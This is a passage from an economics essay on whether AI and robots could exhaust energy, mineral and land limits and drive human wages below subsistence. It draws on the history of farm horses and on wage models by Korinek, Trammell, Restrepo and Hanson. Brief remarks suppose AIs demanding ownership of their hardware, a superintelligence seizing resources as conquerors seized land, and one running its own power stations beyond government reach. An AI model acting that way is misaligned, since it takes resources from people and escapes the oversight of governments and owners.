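| 85 °C | Water boils (Freitas's formula) | 3.7 × 10^17 | 14 |

The table probably gives too many doublings, because the calculations leave out the extra warming from water vapour. After 10 or 11 doublings, heat from industry would bring the Earth to the limit of what a moist atmosphere can radiate, and a runaway greenhouse effect could begin. If industry doubles every year, that is only three or four years before Freitas's formula gives 100 °C.

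How much industry heats the planet depends on where it gets its energy. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel, and practically all of it becomes heat. Solar panels mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than the surface they cover and so reflect less light back into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* calculates that a perfectly efficient black panel adds heat equal to at most about 30 per cent of the power it collects. Davidson and Hadshar's 10^14 robots would warm the Earth by about 6 °C if they got their 10^16 watts from fusion, but by no more than about 2 °C if they got that power from such panels.

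Real solar panels do worse because they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose that 100 watts of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 30. A black panel absorbs all 100 and turns 20 into electricity, so the planet gains 30 watts of heat for 20 watts of useful power. Today's nuclear plants release about twice as much heat for the same electricity, and panels over dark forest or open sea would add hardly any. The advantage of solar power therefore depends on how efficient the panels are and where they stand.

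Even a very large supply of fusion fuel would not sustain exponential growth for long. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to meet present energy demand for about 25 billion years. If energy use doubled every year, the deuterium would last about 34 years, but the heat would become unbearable within ten years. Their simulation leaves out this heat limit and lets fusion grow by 15 per cent a year until the deuterium runs out around 2200. By then, the Earth would have to be at about 7,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate the heat away.

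### Minerals and the speed of mining

Robots also need materials. Davidson and Hadshar call this an important subject for further research but expect energy to run out first. They point out that people have historically substituted other materials for scarce ones, and that the human body does physical work although it consists mainly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. If 10^14 robots weighed 70 kg each and had the same composition as the human body, they would contain more carbon than all living things, but only about 4 per cent of the carbon dissolved in the oceans. However, nobody knows how to build such robots.

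Robots built with today's methods need metals such as copper. If each robot contained one kilogram of copper, 10^14 robots would require 100 billion tonnes. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and the deposits that geologists have found or expect to find hold roughly 6 billion tonnes. Aluminium is more than a thousand times as common in the Earth's crust and could replace copper in most wiring, though the wires would have to be thicker. Davidson and Hadshar have this kind of substitution in mind.

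Ordinary rock also contains copper, at about 60 grams per tonne, so a kilogram would take 17 tonnes of rock. Grinding that much rock uses roughly as much energy as a 100-watt robot uses in five months, and chemical processing would take more. An economy with enough energy could get copper for all the robots this way, but it would have to dig up the top four metres of every continent, including land that people use.

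A more immediate objection is that mining is slow. Finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining usually takes more than a decade. Planning and permits take about two more years, and construction another two and a half. Long delays do not by themselves prevent fast growth. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years to build, they can start eight times as many mines in each three-year round. This becomes impossible once the doubling time is much shorter than the construction time. On the six-year path, the number of robots rises from 51 million to 10^14 in the last nine months, so at today's construction speed, no mine started in that period would open before it ended. Robots working around the clock could build faster, but they would have to speed up mining about as much as they speed up everything else.

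The equipment that turns ore into usable products may run short even earlier. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI’s Hidden Mineral Crisis*, argue that the main mineral constraints on AI data centres lie in power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity rather than in chips. Robots could build more of all three, so these shortages need not last, but they could be painful. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* expects demand for energy and raw materials to raise prices throughout the economy while competition from robots lowers people's incomes.

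Davidson and Hadshar have the better argument about the final limit, because energy seems harder to do without than any single element. Their critics are more convincing about the pace, since slow mining could easily stretch the growth from six years to several decades.

### What growth into space would change

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to slow near the Earth's carrying capacity until machines can expand beyond it. Collectors orbiting the Sun could gather up to two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Asteroids would supply metals, and factories in space would radiate their heat directly into the surrounding cold. Nachtrieb and Smith see the beginnings of this in plans for orbiting data centres, including an application by SpaceX to launch a constellation of them. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rival rocket company.)

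Collecting energy in space would not raise the heat limit on Earth. If satellites beamed power down to factories on the ground, or mirrors directed extra sunlight there, nearly all of that energy would become additional heat, just as with fusion. Only industry that both collected and used its energy in space would escape the limit.

The speed of light would remain as well. Once a civilisation uses all the Sun's output, it can grow only by reaching other stars. Its energy supply then rises with the volume of space it occupies, which is proportional to the cube of the radius. If the supply grows at a rate r, the radius has to grow at a third of that rate, and Nachtrieb and Smith's condition that the edge cannot move faster than light gives

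largest radius = 3c / r

where c is the speed of light. At 1 per cent growth a year, exponential expansion could continue to a radius of 300 light years. With a one-year doubling time the limit is 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star.

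## Horses after the engine: comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

A shortage of energy or land would put people out of work only if keeping them alive cost more than their work was worth. This has already happened to the horses that pulled America's ploughs and wagons. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that it might also happen to people. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on his warning, most economists now scoff at the comparison, partly because the long rise in American unemployment stopped after 1982. The horses' history is still useful because only some steps of the argument about human workers held for horses.

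### Forty years of decline

Horses in towns lost their work before horses on farms did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how tractors spread across American farms, reports that the number of non-farm horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number of horses and mules on farms kept rising until 1918, when it reached 26.7 million, and then took about forty years to fall below 3 million.

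The table shows the decline on farms. J. J. Csorba compiled most of the animal counts for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). The last count comes from the 1959 farm census in USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*. The other columns are from Olmstead and Rhode, who took the shares of farms from the agricultural censuses.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power |
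|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | nearly 26 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 | under 3 million | 72% | 97% (1960) |

Tractors overtook horses and mules in pulling power during the 1930s but did not outnumber them until much later. The 1954 census counted about 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million of the animals, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

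Farmers gave up horses one task at a time. The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were enormous. They could plough, harrow and drive stationary machines with a belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which came out in 1924, could do this and was among the first tractors with a power take-off, a shaft that drives the machine the tractor is towing. Rubber tyres, which spread quickly from 1932, let tractors take over hauling. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. Until then many farmers had to own horses as well as a tractor, and in 1940 four out of five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

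The last tasks left to horses and mules were light ones on small farms, many of them in the South, where labour was cheap. According to a 1956 survey that Csorba reports, they still planted about 12 per cent of the land under corn and cotton and mowed 5 per cent of the hay. Two-thirds of the farms that used them did so on fewer than ten days that year.

People who do the last human tasks in an automated factory might earn more as those tasks become the bottleneck. But horses did not become more valuable when weeding corn was one of the last jobs left to them, because America had millions more horses than the work required.

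### Cheap horses and cheap hay

The price a farmer will pay for a horse depends on how much he expects its work to earn beyond the cost of its keep. After adjusting for inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. The price of hay also fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Tractors contributed to both declines by competing with horses for work and by raising farm output, which lowered crop prices. Cheaper horses and feed then made it easier to keep farming with horses. Olmstead and Rhode think this helps explain why horses and tractors coexisted for so long, and why most studies find little difference between their costs.

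Breeders reacted to the tractor faster than farmers did. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a mature horse by the cost of raising a colt, and are tempted to call the result "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, a similar ratio in finance. Raising a colt loses money when the ratio is below 1. The ratio and the share of colts in the herd both fell steeply in the early 1920s, when fewer than one farm in ten had a tractor.

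The herd therefore shrank largely because breeders did not replace old animals. Judging by Csorba's figures, most horses probably escaped slaughter, despite the common claim that the car sent them to the glue factory. From 1940 to 1958 the number on farms fell by about 11.4 million, while federally inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million, mostly for dog and cat food. Some others may have gone to plants without federal inspection. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. By 1999 Americans had about 5.3 million horses and related animals, nearly all for recreation.

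### Hot dogs and buns

Economists who doubt that people will go the way of horses usually appeal to comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky, who accepts the theorem but does not think it will protect people from a superintelligence, explains it with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours of work and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, 10 hot dogs take 10 hours, and so do 15 buns. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade they need

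Freedonia: 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours

Sylvania: 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50 hours

Now suppose that Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia then makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns:

Freedonia: 1.5 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 25 hours

Sylvania: 4.5 × 10 = 45 hours

Both countries eat as much as before and work less. They gain because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2¼ buns and Sylvania only 1½. Any exchange rate between those two figures leaves both countries better off, and here a hot dog trades for 2 buns.

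### If computing power stays scarce

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith applies this reasoning to a world in which AI is better than people at every task. Unlike people, AI needs computing power. However much of it there is, the supply at any moment is limited, so its owners have to choose what to use it for.

In Smith's example, an AI can use one gigaflop of computing power to do either $1,000 worth of a doctor's work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor does $200 worth of work in an hour. If the AI sees the patient, its owner gives up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical work. The AI should therefore do the engineering and leave the patient to the human, even though it is five times as productive as a doctor.

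Smith thinks such work could pay very well, because AI would make society rich. If average output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut. He thinks this would hold even if computing power were abundant. More AI would produce more wealth, which would increase demand for whatever AI does best, so there would always be more valuable work for it to do than seeing patients.

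That does not follow if computing power is cheap to expand. Its owners will keep adding to it as long as an extra gigaflop earns more than it costs. Suppose the cost falls to $50. Competition would push the price of an appointment with an AI towards $50, and if patients cared only about results, a human doctor who is a fifth as good could charge about $10. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but might not earn enough to live on.

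Smith's main evidence that computing power will stay expensive is Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But newer factories make far more powerful chips, and a given amount of computing became much cheaper over the same decades that factories became more expensive. Chips were also among the parts that designers of self-copying factories most wanted to import. Smith's limit on computing power is the same kind of gap in closure, and it could support wages only until replicators made their own chips.

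When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain. He wrote that it depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. That limit could be a shortage of computing power or a law restricting the land and energy data centres may use.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, adds that human work often uses up something valuable. A human driver needs a van that an AI would drive more safely, and a human surgeon operates on a patient whom an AI would be more likely to cure. For many jobs, explaining the task to a person might take longer than having an AI do it. A commenter answers that people would be far cheaper to hire, since using an AI for the job would mean taking it off something like fusion research. Low pay can make up for slow work, but not for damage that costs more than the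 job is worth.

### A horse worth less than its hay

An owner can use comparative advantage to decide which worker should do which task, but not whether each worker is worth keeping. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows this with a farm. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who has 3 acres to plough each day and hires out any spare time for hauling should give one acre to the horse, so that the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles.

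If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 on each day it works. If its keep costs 50 cents a day, it earns twice its keep on those days, but it also has to eat when there is nothing to plough. If it works 150 days a year, it brings in $150 and costs $182.50. The farmer is better off without it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing is unchanged.

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that all of them could have kept their jobs at some wage, but this wage "did not pay for their feed" (quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, The Geography of Transport Systems).

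In America, however, feed was becoming cheaper while horses were losing work. When a reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* asked how both could be true, the author suggested that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, did not fall with the price of hay. Americans spent 792 million hours looking after horses in 1944, or about 63 hours for every horse and mule on farms, according to figures Olmstead and Rhode cite. Smith likewise thinks that land for stables and human time became scarce, not food.

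According to the argument about human workers, a shortage will make their upkeep expensive. Horses were replaced without a shortage of feed, because the value of their work fell more than the cost of keeping them. People could therefore become unprofitable to employ even if food stayed cheap. But the history of horses provides no evidence that machines would make food expensive, which is what would threaten people who live on savings or a pension.

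The last step of the argument fits the horses much better. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on farms and elsewhere ate the output of about 27 per cent of America's harvested cropland. The land that grew their feed shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, so the owners did gain by putting the horses' share to another use.

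### What Ricardo's theorem takes for granted

In Ricardo's theorem, the alternative to trade is self-sufficiency. If the Sylvanians dislike Freedonia's terms, they can go back to working 50 hours and eating their own hot dogs. A horse could not support itself this way, and neither can a person who owns no land and whose wage does not buy enough food. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour "goes on existing", and adds that "it's not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on."

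The theorem also assumes that neither country takes the other's land. Freedonia saves only one hour in 26 by trading. If Sylvania's fields would save it three hours, and seizing them took only one, Freedonia would gain twice as much from conquest as from trade. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. Settlers could gain by trading with Native Americans, but the land was sometimes worth more to them than the trade. He applies the same reasoning to the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

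A paper discussed at the Hoover Institution also uses the horse to argue that neither trade nor competition among several superintelligences would protect people from them. Competition among farmers did not help horses, since a farmer who kept unprofitable animals had higher costs than his neighbours.

### How far people resemble horses

In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok expects people to fare better than horses did. He thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at every task, whereas the lead of AIs over people varies widely from task to task. Unlike horses, people can also operate machines. Machinery lets each farmer produce much more, so farmers still earn a living although food is cheap. Finally, the people who own the AIs can spend their income on things that other people make or do.

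The history of the tractor counts against his view of substitution. Tractors could plough long before they could weed or haul, and Olmstead and Rhode call tractors and horses imperfect substitutes during those decades. Horses stayed useful for longer because of these limits, which engineers removed one by one. A machine can replace a worker if it is the cheaper choice for every task, even if its advantage varies from one task to another.

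Tabarrok's point about tools is stronger, though horses also benefited from new technology for a long time. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart on a road. Competition from the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

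DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, sees a similar pattern in computer programming, where better tools have so far made software cheaper to write and expanded its uses instead of eliminating programmers. Horses had an equally encouraging record in 1900, but it ended when a machine arrived that could do both the new jobs and the old ones.

Ownership is a much clearer difference between people and horses, since horses owned nothing, but it does not help people who own little besides their ability to work. Smith also worries that AIs might one day demand and get ownership of the equipment they run on. The profits would then no longer go to people.

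The tractor displaced farm workers as well as horses, so the two can be compared directly. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year, equal to the labour of 1.7 million people, or about 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Unlike the horses, these people could move to a city, learn another trade, bargain over their pay and vote. Olmstead and Rhode think that using land no longer needed to grow horse feed almost certainly lowered farm prices, and that this added to the pressure for government farm programmes.

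Retraining worked because tractors couldn't do the jobs in the cities. It would help much less if machines were better at every job and cheap to copy. Estimating how far wages would then fall requires formal models.

In some ways people might be worse placed than horses were. AIs need energy just as people do, whereas tractors did not need the hay that horses ate. A commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that towns rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. He suggests that people might likewise become less productive once nearly all their colleagues were AIs. The essay accepts, however, that AI could lower the cost of living more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse. Cheap robot builders and doctors would reduce the price of housing and medicine, though they could not increase the supply of land.

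### Bidding for energy

Smith concedes that his argument fails if energy becomes the only limit on AI. If AI owners could turn any extra energy into computing power, they might outbid people for it, and he writes that it could then make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He gives two milder precedents. Agricultural companies use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves local households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

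He expects most governments to prevent this outcome by taxing the owners of AI or limiting the resources it may use, because societies seem not to let a few people own everything while everyone else dies. He can imagine a small group of owners overthrowing governments with armies of robots, but thinks it unlikely. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the argument now rests on a hope about politics, not an economic guarantee that people will find work.

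The hope is reasonable where people have power over their government, as American farmers did between the wars. Smith's Indian example is less reassuring, because the victims lived under a colonial government they could not vote out. His remedy also assumes that people still own the AIs. A government can tax a company or cut off its electricity, but it would find it much harder to do either to a superintelligence that ran its own power stations and factories.

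## Wages when workers can be copied

Farmers gave up horses when the animals' work earned less than it cost to keep them. Economists have asked whether machines could likewise push people's wages below the cost of living. In their models, machines can do every job and owners can keep building more of them. The simplest such model includes only land, workers and technology.

### Land, people and machines

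Suppose that an economy's output is

Y = A × R^α × (L + M)^(1−α)

where R is a fixed factor such as land or sunlight, L is the number of people, M is the number of machines that do the same work, and A measures how good the technology is. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the owners of R. Adding L and M together means that an employer does not care which of them does a job. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, adds people and machines together in the same way. His formula has ordinary capital in place of land, but he expects land, energy and raw materials to become the scarce inputs.

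The wage is what one more worker adds to output, and the rent is what one more unit of land adds. Differentiating the formula gives

wage = (1 − α) × A × (R / (L + M))^α

rent = α × A × ((L + M) / R)^(1−α)

More workers on the same land therefore lower the wage and raise the rent. Take α = 0.3 and let machines raise the workforce 10,000-fold. (Davidson and Hadshar's limit of 10^14 robots would be nearly 30,000 for every human worker.) The wage falls by a factor of 10,000^0.3, or about 16, and the rent rises by a factor of 10,000^0.7, or about 630. If output was 100 at the start, it divides like this:

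| | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 63,100 |
| Rent for landowners | 30 | 18,900 |
| Earnings of machines | 0 | 44,200 |
| Wages of all people | 70 | 4.4 |

The fall is much larger if we measure the wage in land. Dividing the wage by the rent gives

wage / rent = ((1 − α) / α) × R / (L + M)

A has dropped out. With 10,000 times as many workers, a day's pay rents a ten-thousandth as much land, however good the technology is.

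Better technology can still restore the amount of manufactured goods that wages buy. If A rises 16-fold, a day's pay buys as many chairs and telephones as before. But landowners gain from the better technology too, and rent ends up 10,000 times higher. Similarly, if everyone in a seaside town earned twice as much, they could all buy twice as many shoes but not twice as much seafront, because the amount of seafront is fixed.

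A land share of 0.3 is high for a modern economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of output. With α = 0.05, the wage measured in goods falls by only 37 per cent, which 23 years of growth at 2 per cent would offset. Measured in land, the wage still falls 10,000-fold. The model assumes that firms can always produce more from the same land by adding workers. Trammell and Korinek explain that if firms cannot, landowners' share of output eventually approaches 100 per cent and growth stops. They think such a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

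### When machines would raise wages

Without a fixed factor, copying workers would not lower wages in this model. If α is zero, the wage is A, however many machines there are. Trammell thinks that people who expect wages to fall often overlook this. They ask why anyone would hire them at a decent wage if a robot could do the same job for the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He replies that if nothing is in fixed supply, the kilowatt-hour can produce many valuable goods, so its owner gets a high price for it and the worker need not lose anything.

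Machines also have to be very close substitutes for people. Trammell gives an example in which they are not quite perfect ones:

Y = (√K + √L)²

where K is all capital, including robots, and the technology terms equal 1. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the worker earns 2. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,201 and the worker earns 101. Her share has dropped from a half to 1 per cent, but her wage is 50 times higher because she still adds something that machines do not fully replace.

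Wages can also fall when land is plentiful, if owners use their resources to build robots instead of equipment for people. Trammell and Korinek model an economy with one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. If equipment earns a third of the output in the human sector, wages there rise only if technology that helps people improves at least half as fast as the robots do. Otherwise, as robots improve, owners shift so many resources from equipment to robots that each worker produces less.

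### The race between automation and investment

Machines will probably not take over every job at once. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. It divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. In the model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount rises over time. People can do all the tasks, and the economy needs all of them.

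Automating a task raises output because machines can then help with more of the work. It also crowds people into the tasks that remain. Workers earn more than machines as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and K / L is the amount of capital per worker, in units that each do one worker's job. With ten units per worker, people keep their advantage until machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or 91 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's example with these numbers, total wages climb until about 80 per cent of tasks are automatable. From about 83 per cent they drop by some 85 per cent.

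More investment raises the left side of the inequality and so protects wages. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow by about 2 per cent a year if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. They grow fastest, at 18 per cent a year, if machines take over 9 per cent a year. If machines take over more than 18 per cent a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

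| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent fewer each year, but never none | Keep rising |
| Slower AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Faster AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but hard ones remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
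| Business as usual with a fixed factor | 1 per cent fewer each year, but never none | Peak after about 10 years, then fall |

The last scenario matters most for the argument about human workers, because wages stop rising in it even though some tasks still need a person. Korinek and Suh add minerals or matter as a fixed factor with a 10 per cent share of output. Each new machine then adds less output than the one before, and savers stop investing once the return drops to the minimum they will accept. Capital per worker stops growing, but automation continues, and after about 25 years people earn no more than machines.

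Trammell disputes how far wages fall in these simulations. Under Korinek and Suh's formulas, full automation without a fixed factor leaves the wage about 64 per cent below its starting level. Trammell argues that this figure depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes, and reports that Korinek told him nothing in particular justifies that choice. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how suddenly wages could fall than of how far they would fall.

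Korinek and Suh also find that wages could recover if machines automated research, because A would then rise faster and faster. They expect fixed factors to limit this growth eventually, but they do not combine the two effects in one model. In the simple land model, even an accelerating rise in A would not help workers buy land.

### What it costs to replace a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that after AGI arrives and computing power becomes abundant, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a job takes a tenth of a data centre, the worker earns what that tenth could produce elsewhere. People whose work has not been automated earn less than this, because otherwise automating it would be profitable. Their wages stay positive but no longer rise with output.

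Restrepo reports estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of all computation, and almost all income would go to the owners of computers.

Restrepo argues that total wages would nevertheless be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient market their existing jobs must already pay at least that much. But the zone would also need land, and in the example with 10,000 times as many workers, rent would be 630 times what it was before. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other finite resources, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy as well.

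Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise Restrepo in *Discussion*, their response to him, for defining AGI in economic terms, and they call his predictions striking. Those predictions concern a world with far more computing power than today's. Restrepo cites a present capacity of 10^21 operations a second, enough to match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even if matching a brain takes only 10^16 operations a second, that capacity would have to double about 28 times to provide 10,000 machine workers for every human worker.

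A much older model gives a bleaker result. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written in 2001, has computers take over human jobs once they are cheap enough. From then on, competition keeps the yearly wage at

wage = price of a machine worker × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)

The owner of a machine worker has to earn enough to cover interest on the purchase price and the machine's loss of value. If the machine costs $100,000, interest is 5 per cent and prices halve every two years, the wage is about $40,000. Ten years later the wage is about $1,240. Hanson notes that wages might fall below what a person needs to survive if machines need less.

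Wages settle at a steady level in Restrepo's model and keep falling in Hanson's mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's model, each extra unit of computing power eventually adds the same amount to output. Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, as would happen if one input were fixed, so each new machine adds less than the last. With his numbers, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. He also cited his earlier projection that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. That did not happen, but his wage formula does not depend on the date.

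### Feeding a person and powering a machine

To compare a wage with the cost of staying alive, we need to know how much land a person uses. A human body uses 100 watts, or 3.2 billion joules of food a year. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, or 49 billion joules, so one person needs roughly 640 square metres. Sunlight on that plot averages about 130 kilowatts over day and night, and less than a thousandth of this energy ends up in the person's food.

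Solar panels on the same plot would do far better. At 40 watts per square metre, they would supply about 25 kilowatts, enough for 250 machines that each use 100 watts. No robot can yet do everything a person can on so little power. One of today's leading AI chips alone uses about 1,000 watts, so the plot could power only about 23 robots that each carried one.

But food can also be made without fields. Some bacteria live on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water, and a few companies already make protein from them. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take 500 watts, or 12.5 square metres of solar panels.

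| Worker | Power supply | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Person who eats wheat | 100 watts of food | 640 m² |
| Person who eats food made with electricity | 500 watts of electricity | 12.5 m² |
| Robot with one current AI chip | 1,100 watts | 28 m² |
| Robot as economical as a human body | 100 watts | 2.5 m² |

Feeding people takes a lot of land mainly because crops are so inefficient. A person eating food made from bacteria would need less land than a robot with one of today's chips, although the robot could work four times as many hours. These are minimum figures for energy alone, and people also need vitamins, water, housing and years of care before they can work. Farming now uses about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person and twice as much pasture, largely to produce meat and milk.

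How far wages could fall before people starved depends on what they earn now and how much land their food needs. American cropland rents for about $400 a hectare a year, so the wheat plot costs about $25 a year. A worker who earns $60,000 a year could rent some 2,300 such plots. If the amount of land her wage could rent fell 10,000-fold, she could rent less than a quarter of one and would starve without other income. But the land for food made with electricity costs only 50 cents a year, so her reduced wage would still rent 12 times as much as she needed. A worker who earned $3,000 a year and paid the same rents would be unable to afford the wheat plot after a 120-fold fall.

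### How low wages could go

The 10,000-fold example stops at an arbitrary number of machines. Their owners would have reason to build more until the last one earned only enough to cover its upkeep. Ignoring wear and repairs, a machine that runs on 2.5 square metres of panels would then push wages down to the rent on that area. A person would need five times that area even with food made from electricity, and 250 times with wheat. More efficient food production would delay the point at which wages are too low to keep a person alive, but would not prevent it if machines came to need so little area.

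Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. He points out that if machines can replace the missing workers, human deaths no longer have this effect. The lower limit on wages then becomes the cost of the energy a machine needs.

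Barnett thinks wages could crash early if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. He still thinks it plausible that rapid innovation will keep wages up for many years, but he expects innovation to eventually reach physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by 10^129, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

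He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. The 30,000-year calculation is a good reason to expect a limit eventually, but not a reason to expect one within a century.

Slow construction could raise or lower wages. If chips and robots are slow to build, there will be few of them and people will keep their jobs for longer. Restrepo finds that total wages then rise throughout the transition, though pay in particular trades falls at times. If robots are plentiful but power stations and railways are not, the scarce infrastructure acts like a fixed factor and wages fall, at least until someone builds more of it. Restrepo expects the most abrupt losses when computing power is already abundant and a new discovery lets machines do a worker's last remaining task.

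### Jobs that customers want people to do

Some customers may insist on a human worker even if a machine could do the job better. Korinek lists eight reasons why people might still have work after AGI. He expects four to fade: delays in building and installing machines, know-how that nobody has written down, mistrust of AI, and laws that reserve jobs for people. The others may last longer. Parents may want a human carer for their child, football fans may not care how well robots play, and many religions require a human priest. People may also have to judge whether AI systems follow human values. He thinks even these reasons may weaken as machines improve and attitudes change.

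*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises "the relational sector" as a candidate for what will be scarce in an automated economy.

Even a little demand for services that only humans can provide could make wages much higher. Suppose that people in the land model spent 5 per cent of all income on such services. Total human wages would be about 3,200 instead of 4.4, or 45 times what they were before the machines arrived. Rents would have risen 630-fold, so a wage would rent only a fourteenth as much land as at the start, but the American worker could still rent more than 160 wheat plots. Hanson likewise finds that wages keep rising with output if spending on human services remains a constant share of income.

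Restrepo doubts that customers would keep paying ever higher prices for a human. He asks whether they would still insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI that knew them perfectly could give them its full attention. If enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, the cost of that computing power sets a ceiling on the therapist's pay. The dispute is about what future customers will want, which no calculation can settle. A few famous performers might also earn most of the money from work that customers want humans to do.

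Governments could reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation after year 14 of their slower AGI scenario would keep wages growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

### Living without a wage

Wages below subsistence would kill only people who had nothing else to live on. In the example with output of 63,100, landowners receive 18,900 and machine owners receive 44,200. A household with an average share of the land would become about 190 times richer in goods, even though its wages fell by 94 per cent. It could also keep enough land to feed itself, whatever the rent.

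In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be vastly better off after full automation, with investment income among the things that replace their wages. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they published it on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. But Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* attributes a similar view to Hanson. In his view, wages for both humans and robots would fall to subsistence, but biological humans would consume much more because they would own much more than their own labour.

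People who own little would be at risk even if the average person were not. The poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth, and many of them own nothing that would earn rent. They would need support from governments, relatives or charities. This support would be small compared with output. In the example, a tax of about 0.1 per cent would replace all the lost wages, measured in goods.

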